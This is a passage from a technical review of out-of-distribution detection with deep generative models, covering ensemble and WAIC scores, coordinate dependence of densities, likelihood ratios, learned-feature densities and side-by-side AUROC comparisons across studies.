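| *The Signal in the Noise* | Flow matching | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 |

Most of these studies used other kinds of density model, so they are not exact replications. Even so, none of the later groups found gains close to the original ones.

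The small improvements in the table may not mean that the variance detects novelty. Adding random noise to any score pulls its AUROC toward 0.5, which looks like an improvement if the score was ranking inputs backwards. If the scores were Gaussian, noise that tripled their spread would change an AUROC of 0.105 to 0.338, and one of 0.980 to 0.753. *The Signal in the Noise* reports results close to both. Across the six pairs in that test, WAIC beat the raw likelihood only on the two where the raw likelihood was far below chance, and did worse on the other four. The researchers also plotted the variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which overlapped heavily.

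Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's 0.293 is well below both chance and the raw likelihood's score, so noise cannot explain it. Their five VAEs evidently disagreed more about the familiar house numbers than about the unfamiliar photographs.

*The Signal in the Noise* suggests that Choi and colleagues got such a different result because flow-matching models give more stable likelihoods than Glow, so there is less disagreement to detect. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Nalisnick and colleagues also used Glow.

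Small details of training could decide whether an ensemble reverses the ranking. The average gap of about 3,300 bits in the 2018 experiment is 2,290 nats, so the variance across models must be more than 2,290 higher for house numbers than for photographs. If the models agreed perfectly on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers would be enough. That is 0.02 bits per dimension, less than a third of the difference between Glow's training and test images.

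The models must also disagree more about novel images than about familiar ones. If one model adds the same number of nats to every image's negative log-likelihood, all the variances rise equally and the ranking stays the same. If the models differ by a fixed percentage of each image's negative log-likelihood, the images with the highest values get the largest penalty. With a standard deviation of 1%, the 2018 averages imply a penalty of about 5,400 for a photograph and 2,600 for a house number, which would make the reversal worse.

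Separately trained image models may also not make independent errors. Glow models trained on different datasets rank images in nearly the same order, and models that differ only in their initial weights probably agree even more closely. Ensembling seems to help classifiers more reliably. In Ren and colleagues' tests with FashionMNIST and MNIST, averaging the predictions of five classifiers raised the AUROC from 0.734 to 0.839.

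### Sampling many models from one training run

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's Bayesian VAE is meant to produce an ensemble without training each member separately. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until they settle, but their procedure adds carefully scaled noise so that the weights keep moving among settings that explain the data well. Saving the weights after each pass through the training data yields many decoders from one run. In one version, all the decoders share an ordinary encoder. The other version also samples encoders, because a single encoder may give confident but wrong codes for unfamiliar images.

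They also replaced WAIC with a score that measures only disagreement. If p₁(x), …, p_M(x) are the likelihoods under M sampled models, then

wₘ = pₘ(x) / Σⱼ pⱼ(x)  D(x) = 1 / Σₘ wₘ²

The weights w show how much each model contributes to the total likelihood. If all the models agree, every weight is 1/M and D equals M. If one model's likelihood is much larger than the others, D is close to 1, which suggests that the input is unfamiliar. D can be read as the effective number of models still plausible after seeing x. An input that rules out most of them carries a lot of information about the models' parameters, and a familiar input should carry little.

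D leaves out the average likelihood, which is the part of WAIC that ranks simple images backwards. Like a likelihood ratio, it also does not depend on the units of the pixel values. But the models' likelihoods differ so much that D can stay close to 1 for most images. In the invented example above, the highest of the five log-likelihoods is 43 nats above the next, and D is 1.000. If the values were 7 nats apart, D would be only 1.002. D is well above 1 only when at least the two highest log-likelihoods are within a few nats of each other.

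The table gives the AUROCs. In the last row, the VAEs trained on eight of the ten kinds of clothing in FashionMNIST, and the other two were the unfamiliar inputs. The figures in that row are averages over five such splits.

| Trained on | Tested on | Raw likelihood | WAIC | D, shared encoder | D, sampled encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.541 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
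| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Eight kinds of clothing | Two other kinds | 0.565 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

D was much better than WAIC on all three tests. However, the WAIC column used five separately trained VAEs, so the experiment changed both the score and the source of the models and does not show which change mattered more. The raw likelihood on the SVHN row is also unusually low, and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato note that their result differs from the 2018 result.

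*Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (Glazunov and Zarras, 2022) compares this sampling procedure with two others. Bayes by Backpropagation learns a mean and a spread for every decoder weight, so one can sample as many decoders as needed. Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) records how the weights move during ordinary training and fits a Gaussian to them, which adds little computation to training. Glazunov and Zarras report that two simple new scores outperformed the average likelihood, the typicality test, D and WAIC.

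Their formula for WAIC, as printed, takes the mean and variance of the likelihoods instead of the log-likelihoods. This may be a slip in notation, but anyone who implemented the formula literally would lose the variance penalty. For likelihoods around e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, the variance is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the score is effectively the average likelihood.

### The cost and size of an ensemble

Five separate models need five times as much storage as one model, and five times as much computation for training and scoring. In *The Signal in the Noise*, each flow-matching model took about 20 hours to train. Testing WAIC on three training collections required twelve extra models and about 400 extra hours of computing, while the main comparison between datasets took about 100 hours. Computing five likelihoods for an image takes about 1.8 seconds unless they run in parallel. Sampling decoders from one training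 run reduces the computation needed for training but not for scoring, because every decoder must still evaluate the input.

Five models may also be too few. In *Resultant*, Li and colleagues argue that WAIC should improve on the plain likelihood if the ensemble is large enough, but that limited computing resources keep most ensembles to about five models. Their argument assumes that models disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. The flow-matching experiment did not find this pattern, and a larger ensemble would not fix that problem.

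Where the assumption holds, a larger ensemble would measure the disagreement more accurately. With five independent Gaussian values, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. The invented house number has a true variance of 3,600, so the error is about 2,500, which is larger than the 2,290-nat gap that the penalty has to overcome in the 2018 experiment. Fifty models would reduce the error to about 20%, or 730, but training them at 20 hours each would take 1,000 hours for each familiar dataset.

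## What any density score must assume about unfamiliar inputs

Ensembles are used to find errors in the estimated density, but even a density with no errors might not detect novelty reliably. A density depends on the coordinates used to record the inputs, and choosing coordinates involves much more than choosing units. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, for this reason, even an exactly correct density cannot determine on its own which inputs are unfamiliar.

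Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a novelty detector should give the same result for an input after any continuous and reversible change of coordinates. Density thresholds do not meet this requirement, which Le Lan and Dinh base on a comparison to classification. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after reversible conversion to another file format, so under the same ideal conditions a classifier should learn to give it the same label in either format.

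### The same cubes in three coordinates

As in a flow, the density falls where a change of coordinates f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. In one dimension, with z = f(x), the density is divided by the slope of f:

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and the side length x has density 2x. An inspector could instead record the area of a face, x², or the volume, x³. Each measurement determines the other two, so switching between them loses no information. The slopes are 2x for area and 3x² for volume, and dividing the original density by each slope gives densities of 2x / (2x) = 1 for area and 2x / (3x²) = 2/(3x) for volume.

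| Recorded measurement | Density of a 0.2-metre cube | Density of a 0.8-metre cube | Looks more novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0.4 | 1.6 | Small cube |
| Face area | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Volume | 3.33 | 0.83 | Large cube |

All three densities are exact and describe the same cubes, yet Bishop's rule gives three different answers.

Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can make almost any distribution uniform. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, one such change replaces an input's first value with the share of familiar inputs whose first value is lower. It replaces the second with the corresponding share among inputs that have the same first value, and so on to the last. The transformed inputs fill a cube evenly, with density 1 everywhere, so a density threshold can no longer distinguish them. The typicality test fails too, because every log-density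 and the entropy are 0, which makes the test statistic 0 for a batch of any size.

Other changes of coordinates can produce nearly any ranking, even if they alter only one coordinate. Someone could pick a group of familiar inputs making up 5% of all samples, then stretch the space so that this group has density 0.1 and everything else has density 1. Bishop's rule would then flag the chosen group and pass the unfamiliar inputs. A typicality test on single inputs would do the same, because the average log-density is −0.12, while the group's is −2.3 and every other input's is 0.

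Fixing the final distribution in advance does not solve the problem either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a reversible map that swaps any two chosen points and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a flow's latent points follow a standard Gaussian, that does not determine which images belong in its tails.

Nobody distorts images on purpose to defeat a detector, but the usual pixel values already reflect many decisions about sensors, image processing and downsampling. Le Lan and Dinh give an example with 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the shades of black occupy a thousand times as much of the colour space as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. Both the density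 threshold and the typicality test flag only the dark grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice. (The white share printed in the paper, 1001⁻³, must be a misprint for 1/1001, since only that makes the densities equal.)

The argument applies only to densities of continuous quantities. PixelCNN gives each image a probability, which relabelling the images would not change, so coordinate dependence cannot be the direct cause of PixelCNN's reversal in the 2018 result. Le Lan and Dinh point out that discrete models depend on a similar choice, such as how to divide text into tokens.

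### What a ratio buys

The ratio of two densities stays the same under any reversible change of coordinates, because the change divides both densities by the same slope. Suppose a second factory makes every side length equally likely. Its density is 1 by side length, 1/(2x) by face area and 1/(3x²) by volume. Dividing the first factory's density by the second's gives 2x in every case, which is 0.4 for the small cube and 1.6 for the large one. The small cube is therefore more likely to come from the second factory, whichever measurement the inspector records.

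If the second factory instead made every *volume* equally likely, the ratio would be 2/(3x), and the large cube would look more novel. The ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but it requires choosing an alternative distribution. Thresholding the density alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the coordinates in use. Bishop had already interpreted the rule this way.

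For a single, fully specified alternative q, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate than a threshold on p(x)/q(x). The ratio also determines the probability that an input is unfamiliar. If a share α of all inputs comes from q, Bayes' rule gives

P(unfamiliar | x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · p(x)/q(x))

If a fraction α = 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, an input x is more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar only if p(x)/q(x) is below 1/99. Changing α moves this threshold but does not change how the ratio ranks inputs.

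Järve and colleagues use the lemma to work out when the raw likelihood is the best possible score. It is optimal if q(x)/p(x) depends only on p(x) and falls as p(x) rises. A uniform q meets this condition. For 32 by 32 images, a uniform source produces random pixel values, so the raw likelihood of a perfect model is the best possible detector of random noise.

Likelihood ranks inputs optimally if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed, but uniformity isn't necessary. Suppose the familiar density p is a standard Gaussian and the unfamiliar density q is a Gaussian with the same mean but standard deviation s. Then q(x) is proportional to p(x) raised to the power 1/s², so the likelihood ranks inputs in the best possible order when s is greater than 1 and in exactly the reverse order when s is less than 1. The reversal is consistent with the variance explanation for the house numbers.

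Järve and colleagues suspect that some change of coordinates can always make the unfamiliar source uniform, which would make the likelihood optimal again. But finding those coordinates would require knowing that source.

A likelihood ratio is also optimal only if its alternative distribution matches the unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports results for a VAE trained on FashionMNIST that show how a wrong alternative can worsen detection. The complexity correction raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.165 to 0.932, but lowered it from 1.000 to 0.490 on random noise and from 1.000 to 0.508 on LSUN. A ratio with a learned background model raised the AUROC on MNIST to 0.864, but lowered it on SVHN from 0.998 to 0.546.

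### No score works against every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that such trade-offs are unavoidable. A score reduces each image to one number, so many different images share the same value. An unfamiliar source can therefore produce each value exactly as often as the familiar source does, even though it produces the images that share that value in different proportions. The detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate at any threshold. This holds even when the score uses the exact density of the familiar source, so better training does not help.

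The Gaussian samples with their minus signs removed are one such source. In a similar example, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath move samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line without changing their distances from the centre. The likelihood and the typicality test then both have an AUROC of 0.5.

A novelty score does worse than chance on a source made by removing from the familiar source the half of its inputs with the higher scores. If the score has no ties, its AUROC for detecting inputs from this new source against the original is 0.25.

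The theorem does not imply that sources like these are common. A detector could fail on contrived examples and still detect every unfamiliar input it receives in use. But the theorem does mean that nobody can call one score better than another without specifying the unfamiliar inputs.

### Typicality or misestimation

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also dispute the typical-set explanation of the 2018 result. The *support* of a source is the set of inputs it can produce. They consider it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers have disjoint supports, since nobody would expect the CIFAR-10 source to produce a house number even in infinitely many draws. A perfect model would then give every house number a density of zero, so Bishop's rule would work perfectly, and any high density for a house number would be an error in the model. They concede that the assumption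 cannot be tested.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density, so the supports would overlap. But a positive density can be extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and every house number differs from every possible photograph by at least 10 levels per pixel value (root mean square). The noise term alone would add about 3,072 × 10² / 2, or 150,000 nats, to a house number's negative log-density, while the average for photographs is about 7,400 nats under Glow. In pixel coordinates, a perfect model would still rank house numbers far below photographs.

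The typical-set explanation requires images of house numbers to lie within the support of the photograph distribution, in a region with high density but almost no total probability. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that no detector could then separate the two sources perfectly. This is true but a weak objection, because the unavoidable error could be far too small to measure.

Their objection to the typical set is stronger. For the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the typical set contains sequences with about 80 heads in 100 flips. Replacing one of these with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so a small set with high probability need not exclude the densest point. People find 100 heads suspicious because they can imagine another source that would produce it, such as a coin with two heads. No similarly plausible source favours one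 particular jumble of 80 heads and 20 tails. Typicality thus seems convincing here because people have an alternative source in mind, which the definition of typicality does not include.

Li and colleagues make a related point about the high-dimensional Gaussian. The all-zero point is highly atypical in its distance from the centre but typical in the average of its coordinates, which is also close to 0 for genuine samples, so someone has to decide which property matters.

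An explanation based on misestimation must still account for why a model gives house numbers high density but never generates them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show how small the error can be. Suppose a familiar source produces a million equally likely inputs and an unfamiliar source produces a hundred others. If a model moves 0.01% of its probability from the million to the hundred, each unfamiliar input becomes slightly more probable than each familiar one. The average negative log-likelihood of familiar inputs rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats.

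The 2018 averages allow a similar calculation for images. House numbers take 6,319 bits to encode under the Glow trained on SVHN and 7,339 bits under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. If a perfect model of photographs gave 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its probability to the SVHN model, house numbers would take the observed 7,339 bits. The model would practically never generate a house number, and its likelihood on photographs would not measurably change. For house numbers to need as many bits as photographs, the share would have to fall to about 2⁻⁴³²². Training on photographs alone can hardly distinguish between these shares.

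Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also blame maximum-likelihood training, which heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to training images but barely penalises it for giving a little to other inputs. To test whether the architecture could do better, they retrained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST images while lowering that of MNIST digits. Over five runs, the AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothes fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats. This shows that two models can fit clothes almost equally well but differ in whether they rank digits above or below them, although the retrained model is not a usable detector because its training used the digits.

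### Evidence that separates the explanations

The success of two-sided tests does not show whether a model's likelihoods are correct. Wang and colleagues took the success of their white-noise test as a sign that a generative model may be well calibrated even when likelihood tests fail. But Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that typicality tests would also work if the model were wrong. Held-out familiar images have about the same likelihoods as the training images, so an unusually high likelihood stands out whether or not it is correct.

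Experiments that change the model but keep the data fixed are more informative, because the true density of the data does not depend on a network's architecture or training objective. The retrained PixelCNN++ is one example. Another is the Glow with fully connected layers, which detected digits much better than the convolutional version. Both results suggest that the reversal comes largely from how the models extrapolate.

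This kind of error need not differ from model to model. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that ordinary training keeps only one of many plausible density models. An ensemble should reveal the uncertainty this leaves out. But if the architecture and training objective cause the error, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath suggest, five networks that share both may all make the same error. That would help explain why later groups could not reproduce the original WAIC gains.

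The typical set still describes a real property of the fitted models. In the flow that Kamkari and colleagues trained on clothes, digits had higher likelihoods than the model's own samples, so a region can have high density and negligible probability. The two explanations are compatible if typicality describes the fitted model and misestimation explains why the model differs from the data. But researchers have not settled the matter. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* still cites Le Lan and Dinh for the claim that the reversal can occur with a perfect density model.

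### Why a worse model can detect better

If the supports overlap, improving a density model can make it a worse detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath showed this using a published Glow model as the source of familiar images, so they knew the true density. They drew 40,000 images from that model and briefly trained a smaller Glow on them. The smaller model needed 3.67 bits per dimension for new samples, compared with 3.45 for the true density. Yet it detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. Its errors had increased the bits needed for faces more than the bits needed for familiar images.

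Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Familiar numbers come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The density model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. Setting this mean to 0 matches the familiar distribution exactly, but moving it below 0, away from the unfamiliar numbers, improves detection. The table adds AUROCs calculated for this example and for a second unfamiliar source on the other side of 0.

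| Mean of the density model | Unfamiliar mean is 2 | Unfamiliar mean is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect model) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |

The wrong model does better only because its error happens to help against one alternative distribution. Li and colleagues argue that density-based methods estimate the wrong quantity, p(x), when a detector needs the probability that x comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability also depends on the density of unfamiliar inputs, which p(x) contains no information about.

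This criticism is right about what a density can guarantee, but a density-based detector can still work well in practice if the distribution it implicitly assumes for unfamiliar inputs is close enough to the actual one.

### Density estimation on learned features

If pixels are poor coordinates, features from a trained network may be better. They are also coarser, because the network discards details. Li and colleagues illustrate why this can help, using the example of a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of individual breeds assigns each dog a probability 100 times lower than it assigns each cat. A model that records only "dog" or "cat" would be better suited to detecting other kinds of animal.

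Järve and colleagues tested the idea with a ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the familiar classes. They took the values from the layer just before its output, rescaled each to mean 0 and variance 1, and trained a diffusion model on them. They ran the diffusion process as a deterministic flow to compute log-likelihoods. One score was the full log-likelihood, and another was the log-density of the latent point alone. The table compares these scores with a simple Gaussian fitted to the same features and with the best of six established detectors that used the same classifier. "Near" collections resemble the familiar images more than "far" ones do. All figures are AUROCs.

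| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Full log-likelihood | Latent part | Simple Gaussian | Best established detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.754 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.672 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.709 | 0.837 |
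| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.939 |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the full log-likelihood detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.933 and CIFAR-100 with 0.865. Glow's raw likelihood on pixels had scored about 0.08 and 0.58. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the classifier was trained with CIFAR-10's labels and Glow was not. Still, it shows that thresholding a likelihood does not always produce the reversal.

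The results on ImageNet-200 were much worse. The full log-likelihood was close to chance on the near collections, and even the simple Gaussian did better. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model may have been too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. They also tried a score based on the classifier's five most probable classes. It averages the diffusion model's denoising error at the highest noise level for each class, then checks whether one class clearly fits best. This score reached 0.809 and 0.857 on ImageNet-200, but it relies on the classifier's predictions as well as the diffusion model.

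On both CIFAR datasets, the diffusion model detected unfamiliar images better than the simpler density estimators did. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that worsening a Gaussian's fit to ImageNet features improved detection. A density model's quality evidently does not, in general, predict how well it detects novelty.

If a network maps a dog and a cat to the same features, no score computed from those features, density-based or otherwise, can tell them apart. To estimate this limit, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes absent from the training set.

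Choosing the features also requires an assumption about unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of a widely used distance-based score by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) trains a score-based diffusion model on an encoder's features of familiar images to estimate their density. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) addresses how to choose an encoder when the kind of novelty is unknown. It uses familiar data to convert log-likelihoods under several encoders into p-values, and bases its decision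 on the smallest. This reduces the reliance on any one encoder, but a difference that none of the encoders represents will still go undetected.

### What familiar data alone can teach

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies how much a learner would need to know about unfamiliar inputs if it sees only familiar examples and must then classify a mixture in which a share α is unfamiliar.

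Assuming that familiar and unfamiliar inputs have disjoint supports makes detection perfect with the exact density, but guarantees almost nothing with finite data. Any finite set of examples is consistent with too many pairs of sources for any learning rule to guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all of them, where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from calling everything familiar.

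Detection becomes learnable if the supports of the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are more than a known distance τ apart. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This rule rejects every unfamiliar input, and its false-alarm rate falls toward zero as training examples accumulate. But nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough without a known limit on how widely the familiar inputs spread. In pixel space, the rule could require far more photographs than anyone could collect, because nearly every familiar image must have a training photograph close to it.

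A second argument comes closer to justifying Bishop's rule. It requires that the supports be disjoint and that the familiar density not change faster than a known rate. The density is then zero wherever unfamiliar inputs can occur and low nearby, so regions where it is high enough contain no unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a detector can learn such regions by estimating the density.

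Both guarantees depend on the choice of coordinates, because stretching or squeezing the space changes the gap between the supports and how quickly the density varies. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and common benchmarks happen to have favourable properties.

### The assumption behind each correction

The corrections differ in how much they assume about unfamiliar inputs. A likelihood ratio requires a complete alternative distribution, which one can compare with the inputs a detector is likely to receive. The typicality test, combinations of statistics and ensembles require only that unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in some measurable way. This assumption is weaker, but it does not guarantee optimal detection.

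| Score | What it assumes about unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | They are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates | Simple inputs in regions of high density |
| Ratio to a model of damaged data | They share the familiar background but lack the familiar patterns | Inputs that differ only in texture |
| Ratio to a broad model | They resemble the broad training collection | Inputs that are strange to both models |
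| Complexity correction | They are more probable the smaller their compressed files | Detailed inputs that the compressor stores inefficiently |
| Likelihood with intrinsic dimension | They have low density or can vary in few directions | Dense inputs that vary in as many directions as familiar ones |
| Typicality test | Their average log-likelihood differs from that of familiar inputs | Sources with a matching average |
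| Several statistics of one model | At least one statistic, or a combination, is unusual | Changes that affect none of the chosen statistics |
| Ensemble | Separately trained models disagree more about them | Inputs on which all the models make the same error |
| Density of learned features | The encoder gives them unusual features | Inputs with the same features as familiar ones |

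## Comparing corrected scores on the same data

A fair comparison of corrected scores computes them all from the same trained models on the same inputs and includes the raw likelihood as a baseline. The assumptions behind each correction don't show which will work best on a particular kind of data, and neither do the results that inventors publish for their own scores, because those results come from different density models and test images.

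The baseline is necessary because the same pair of datasets can be easy in one study and hard in another. With CelebA faces as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar ones, five studies report AUROCs of 0.278, 0.404, 0.507, 0.728 and 0.921 for the raw likelihood. The studies used different density models and probably did not all crop and resize the faces the same way. A corrected score with an AUROC of 0.7 on this pair would be a large improvement over the lowest of these baselines but worse than the highest.

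A fair comparison should follow these rules.

1. Compute all the scores afresh from the same trained models, instead of copying published figures.
2. Prepare familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same way. Shrink large images to match small ones, not the reverse.
3. Take the familiar scores from inputs that the model did not train on.
4. Choose settings using familiar data alone. If that is impossible, use unfamiliar data that does not resemble the test data.
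5. Test every pair of datasets in both directions.
6. Include some unfamiliar inputs that are simpler than the training data and some that are more complex.
7. Train several models and report how much the results vary.
8. Report the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate as well as the AUROC.
9. Measure the time per input on the same hardware.

### Five studies side by side

The table gives AUROCs from *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced DoSE, and from four later studies. In each cell, the first number is for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and the second is for the reverse direction. "Ratio" means the likelihood ratio with a background model trained on damaged data, and typicality is computed on single images.

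| Unfamiliar or familiar partner of CIFAR-10 | Score | Morningstar and colleagues (Glow) | Kamkari and colleagues (spline flow) | Li, Wang and colleagues (VAE) | *The Signal in the Noise* (flow matching) | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Raw likelihood | 0.064 / 0.990 | 0.063 / 0.987 | 0.249 / 0.999 | 0.105 / 0.980 | 0.545 / 0.635 |
| SVHN | Ratio | 0.064 / 0.819 | 0.299 / 0.302 | 0.298 / 0.979 | – | – |
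| SVHN | Complexity | – | 0.835 / 0.771 | 0.757 / 0.993 | 0.782 / 0.729 | 0.540 / 0.625 |
| SVHN | Typicality | 0.870 / 0.970 | – | – | 0.790 / 0.954 | 0.714 / 0.957 |
| SVHN | WAIC | 0.143 / 0.802 | – | 0.943 / 0.969 | 0.332 / 0.745 | 0.760 / 0.978 |
| SVHN | DoSE | 0.973 / 0.988 | – | – | 0.802 / 0.984 | 0.752 / 0.911 |
| SVHN | Likelihood regret | – | – | 0.855 / 0.948 | – | – |
| CelebA | Raw likelihood | 0.914 / 0.404 | 0.391 / 0.921 | 0.572 / 0.278 | 0.496 / 0.728 | 0.599 / 0.507 |
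| CelebA | Ratio | 0.914 / 0.323 | 0.396 / – | 0.703 / 0.678 | – | – |
| CelebA | Complexity | – | 0.479 / – | 0.507 / 0.759 | 0.615 / 0.224 | 0.583 / 0.510 |
| CelebA | Typicality | 0.848 / 0.634 | – | – | 0.421 / 0.688 | 0.469 / 0.676 |
| CelebA | WAIC | 0.928 / 0.507 | – | 0.545 / 0.455 | 0.450 / 0.609 | 0.469 / 0.589 |
| CelebA | DoSE | 0.976 / 0.861 | – | – | 0.432 / 0.717 | 0.456 / 0.630 |
| CelebA | Likelihood regret | – | – | 0.616 / 0.705 | – | – |

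Only figures in the same column are comparable. For the last column, Javid and colleagues computed the raw likelihood and the complexity correction with a diffusion model. They list typicality, WAIC and DoSE separately from the diffusion-based scores, so the raw likelihood may not be the right baseline for those three.

### Which corrections keep their advantage

Typicality gave the most consistent results. On the six pairs in *The Signal in the Noise*, it did worse than the raw likelihood on four, by at most 0.075, and better on the other two, by 0.477 and 0.685. An average of ranks doesn't show this difference in size. Morningstar and colleagues ranked the methods on 36 pairs, ten of which used pure noise as the unfamiliar input. The raw likelihood had a better average rank (2.2) than typicality (2.7), WAIC (3.06) or the ratio (4.19), and only DoSE (1.2) beat it.

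When other researchers ran DoSE on house numbers, it still beat the raw likelihood by a wide margin, but its AUROC lead over typicality shrank from 0.103 to 0.012 in *The Signal in the Noise* and to 0.038 in Javid and colleagues' tests. DoSE's original success on CelebA seems largely due to the density model, since the raw likelihood alone detected the faces with an AUROC of 0.914 under Glow, compared with 0.496 under the flow-matching model.

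The complexity correction detected house numbers fairly well in three of the four studies that tried it. But with faces as the familiar images, two studies that used PNG got opposite results. The correction raised the AUROC from 0.278 to 0.759 in Li, Wang and colleagues' study but lowered it from 0.728 to 0.224 in *The Signal in the Noise*. Both changes roughly reversed the original ranking. This would happen if the faces were more complex than the CIFAR-10 photographs in one study and simpler in the other, perhaps because the groups prepared them differently. In Javid and colleagues' tests, the correction changed the AUROC by at most 0.02 on each of twelve pairs. The compressed sizes must have varied very little compared with the likelihoods, which could mean that the two were on different scales.

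The likelihood ratio did worst. With Morningstar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 Glow, its AUROC was within 0.001 of the raw likelihood's on all eight unfamiliar sources, so the background model had almost no effect. Inexperience with the method probably doesn't explain this, since two of its inventors were co-authors. Morningstar and colleagues used a fixed replacement rate of 15% and suggest that the ratio may suit autoregressive models better. When FashionMNIST was familiar and MNIST unfamiliar, the ratio's AUROC was 0.961 in Li, Wang and colleagues' study and 0.666 in Kamkari and colleagues' study. None of these studies repeated the ratio's original image experiment with PixelCNN++, so they show that it transfers poorly to other models but don't show that the original result was wrong.

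WAIC's gains have been replicated in some experiments but not in others. Li, Wang and colleagues trained five VAEs on CIFAR-10 and found that WAIC raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.249 to 0.943, a gain close to the original one. Morningstar and colleagues got only 0.143 with Glow, the model used in the original experiment, even though one of WAIC's inventors was a co-author. Nobody has explained which ensembles will disagree in a way that helps detect novel inputs, so users cannot predict whether WAIC will work.

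When Li, Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, likelihood regret achieved an AUROC of 0.855 on SVHN, close to the 0.875 originally reported. When they trained the VAE on CIFAR-100 instead, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.349. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very similar photographs, so a good result on one pair of datasets is weak evidence that the method will work even on a very similar pair.

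### Checks that change the ranking

Swapping the training and novel datasets shows whether a score depends on what the model learned. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports that the choice of training data has surprisingly little effect on how the likelihood ranks datasets. If it had no effect, an AUROC of 0.1 in one direction would mean 0.9 in the other, and the average would always be 0.5. In *The Signal in the Noise*, the raw likelihood's average for CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 0.54, close to 0.5. The averages for the corrections are 0.54 for WAIC, 0.76 for complexity, 0.87 for typicality and 0.89 for DoSE. Kamkari and colleagues' ratio averages 0.30, because it tended to rate whichever dataset the model had trained on as more novel.

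Several scores that do well on the standard pairs fail this check. In Li, Wang and colleagues' comparison, when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the hierarchical VAE score has an AUROC of 0.891 and a later adaptive ratio has 0.942. When the datasets are swapped, these fall to 0.642 and 0.347, while the raw likelihood has an AUROC of 0.999.

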